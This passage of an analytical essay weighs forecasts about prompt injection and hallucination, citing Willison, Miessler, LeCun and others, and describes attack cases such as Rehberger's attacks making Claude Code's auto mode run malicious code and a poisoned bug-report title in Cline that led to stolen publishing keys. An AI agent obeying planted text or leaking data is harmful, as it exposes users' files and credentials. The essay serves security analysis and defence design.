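Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that a weakness is still a vulnerability when a business has to accept it, just as a pope who walks among crowds is at risk even though the job requires it. Miessler worries that people who treat the weakness as unavoidable will stop looking for new designs. The two disagree mainly about whether to call it a vulnerability, and both want developers to reduce the risk. Miessler also recalls asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a solution in 2025, and says Altman thought it would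 take a fundamental advance in computer science.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful view, treating injection as the first step of a longer attack that defenders can still interrupt at later steps. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does this by limiting the network requests that ChatGPT could use to send data out after being fooled. Willison (2026) welcomed it because ordinary software enforces the limits, but noted that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's default settings. OpenAI's security chief said the mode wasn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful.

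Hopes for a better model depend on research still at an early stage. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge where a text came from partly by its style. Willison reports that rewriting attacks in a different style, without changing their meaning, cut their average success rate from 61% to 10%. The three researchers expect a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to recognise who is really speaking.

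OpenAI argues that hallucination can be reduced because a model can abstain from answering, but it doesn't predict when this will happen. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience are evidence that a large commercial model can avoid many hallucinations this way, though it leaves many questions unanswered.

### Is a 99% defence good enough?

Willison (2025) disputes the claim, often made in defence of partial protection against prompt injection, that no security fix is perfect. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection every time, and a programmer who applies one wrongly can fix the mistake and be fully protected again. If they worked only 99% of the time, Willison argues, nothing people do online that involves a SQL database would be safe.

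People usually reply that society manages fraud and spam without eliminating either. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and people keep using email even though some gets through. Card companies refund stolen payments and treat the losses as a cost of business.

Each side needs a premise about what happens after a failed attack. Suppose each attempt works with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability $d$. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

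$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,d}.$$

With a 99% defence, $p$ is 0.01. If nobody notices failed attacks, $d$ is zero and the attacker always gets through eventually, as Willison assumes. If one failed attack in ten leads to a ban, the attacker's chance of getting through drops to about 9%, and if half do, it drops to about 2%. Logging failed tool calls, as David C advises, would raise $d$, but it does little against someone who has practised on their own copy of the agent.

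The reply also holds only if losses are small or reversible. A bank can refund a card payment, but a company can't undo the leak of its customer list to a competitor. So a defence that works 99% of the time may be fine for an agent that books meeting rooms and unacceptable for one that can read every file in a law firm.

Anthropic has compared the partial defence with the human approval it replaces. In August 2026, the company began making "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for most subscribers. In this mode a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among routine requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers weren't working on their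 own code and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval boxes, but still prefers a sandbox that limits what the agent can reach.

In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published this result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described attacks that got Claude Code to run malicious code. Crosley (2026) reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that they worked in three or four out of five runs, which is too few runs to give a general rate. One reader objected that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. Anthropic's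 result may therefore be accurate for the attacks it covered, but users could still lose their files to attacks like Rehberger's.

### Optimistic predictions that came due

Formal forecasts about these failures, with a date, a probability and a rule for settling the question, are hard to find, but a few informal ones are specific enough to check.

In January 2004, Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." He expected senders to have to solve a puzzle, spend some computing time or risk a small payment. Two years later, spam still made up most of the world's email, and twenty years later the security firm Kaspersky put it at nearly half. Gates was wrong about the date and the method, but filters eventually made spam a minor nuisance for most people by sending most of it to a spam folder.

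Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". They weren't. In November 2025, even the best models gave about as many wrong answers as right ones on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Its questions are deliberately hard, but invented citations were also reaching courts and journals in large numbers that year.

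Altman made a more careful forecast in the same month. He told an audience in India that OpenAI would get hallucination to "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. His prediction of improvement holds up reasonably well, since by early 2025 OpenAI's models answered far more of the SimpleQA questions correctly, especially with web search. But people did not stop talking about hallucination, and three months after the two-year deadline OpenAI itself published a paper on why language models hallucinate.

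### Pessimistic predictions that failed

Pessimists have made mistakes too. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks that models which write one token at a time could not be made factual without a major redesign. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

By LeCun's formula, a model with an error rate of 1% per token would get a 300-token answer right only about 5% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Developers have since trained models to write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes answers in mathematics and programming more accurate, partly because the models correct mistakes in that reasoning. LeCun was right that hallucination would continue, but long answers fail far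 less often than his formula implies.

In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) writes that every six months he predicts a headline-grabbing injection attack, "and every six months it doesn't happen". He predicts one again for 2026, calling it a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents. The name refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986, after its managers had got used to taking risks that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

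In the first months of the year, the closest event to the disaster Willison had predicted involved Cline, a coding tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports. A researcher showed that a prompt injection in a report's title could lead to the theft of the keys for publishing new versions. Cline was slow to respond, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version, which installed an unwanted AI assistant on users' machines but did nothing worse. In August, Willison still expected the disaster but hoped the year would end without it.

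His underlying claim about vulnerability has proved much more accurate than his forecast of harm. Researchers found injection flaws in one product after another, but criminals exploited them less than he expected. Criminals may have had easier methods, such as ordinary phishing, or some of their attacks may have gone unreported. Better model training probably helped too. In June 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If those attempts were typical, the success rate was probably below 0.05%. However, other testers had fooled the same model far more often, using a stronger attack and a different task.

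Rehberger warns that companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The warning is sensible, but it makes the pessimistic forecast hard to refute. A disaster would confirm the forecast, but a year without one wouldn't count against it, because the calm could be read as complacency.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Half a dozen predictions are too few to show how often experts are right, especially since some are famous because they failed. They suggest that knowing how a system fails does little to help experts predict when the failure will end or how much damage it will do. The timing and the damage also depend on what attackers find profitable and what customers will tolerate, and security researchers have no special knowledge of either.

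The agreement about prompt injection is also weaker evidence than the number of names suggests. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions and takes the privilege rule from an exchange between Willison and another programmer. Fogel uses Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. These people read one another and rely on the same fact about token sequences, so their forecasts are closer to one opinion than to five. That opinion should be judged by its argument, which makes a strong case that today's models can't guarantee protection against prompt injection, but a much weaker case that no future design could.

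Commercial interests also make these forecasts harder to judge. Pillar Security benefits if companies worry about prompt injection, while Anthropic benefits if they don't. OpenAI's statement is somewhat more credible because it concerns a flaw in a product OpenAI wants people to use, though OpenAI also benefits from low expectations because its agent will sometimes be fooled.

No one can confirm a forecast that a problem will "never" be solved, though a solution would disprove it. It would be more useful to forecast whether, by the end of 2028, a model with no outside safeguards will resist a practised attacker in all 40 test scenarios, given 200 attempts at each. David C's argument doesn't imply an answer, because a model could pass that test without being guaranteed secure.
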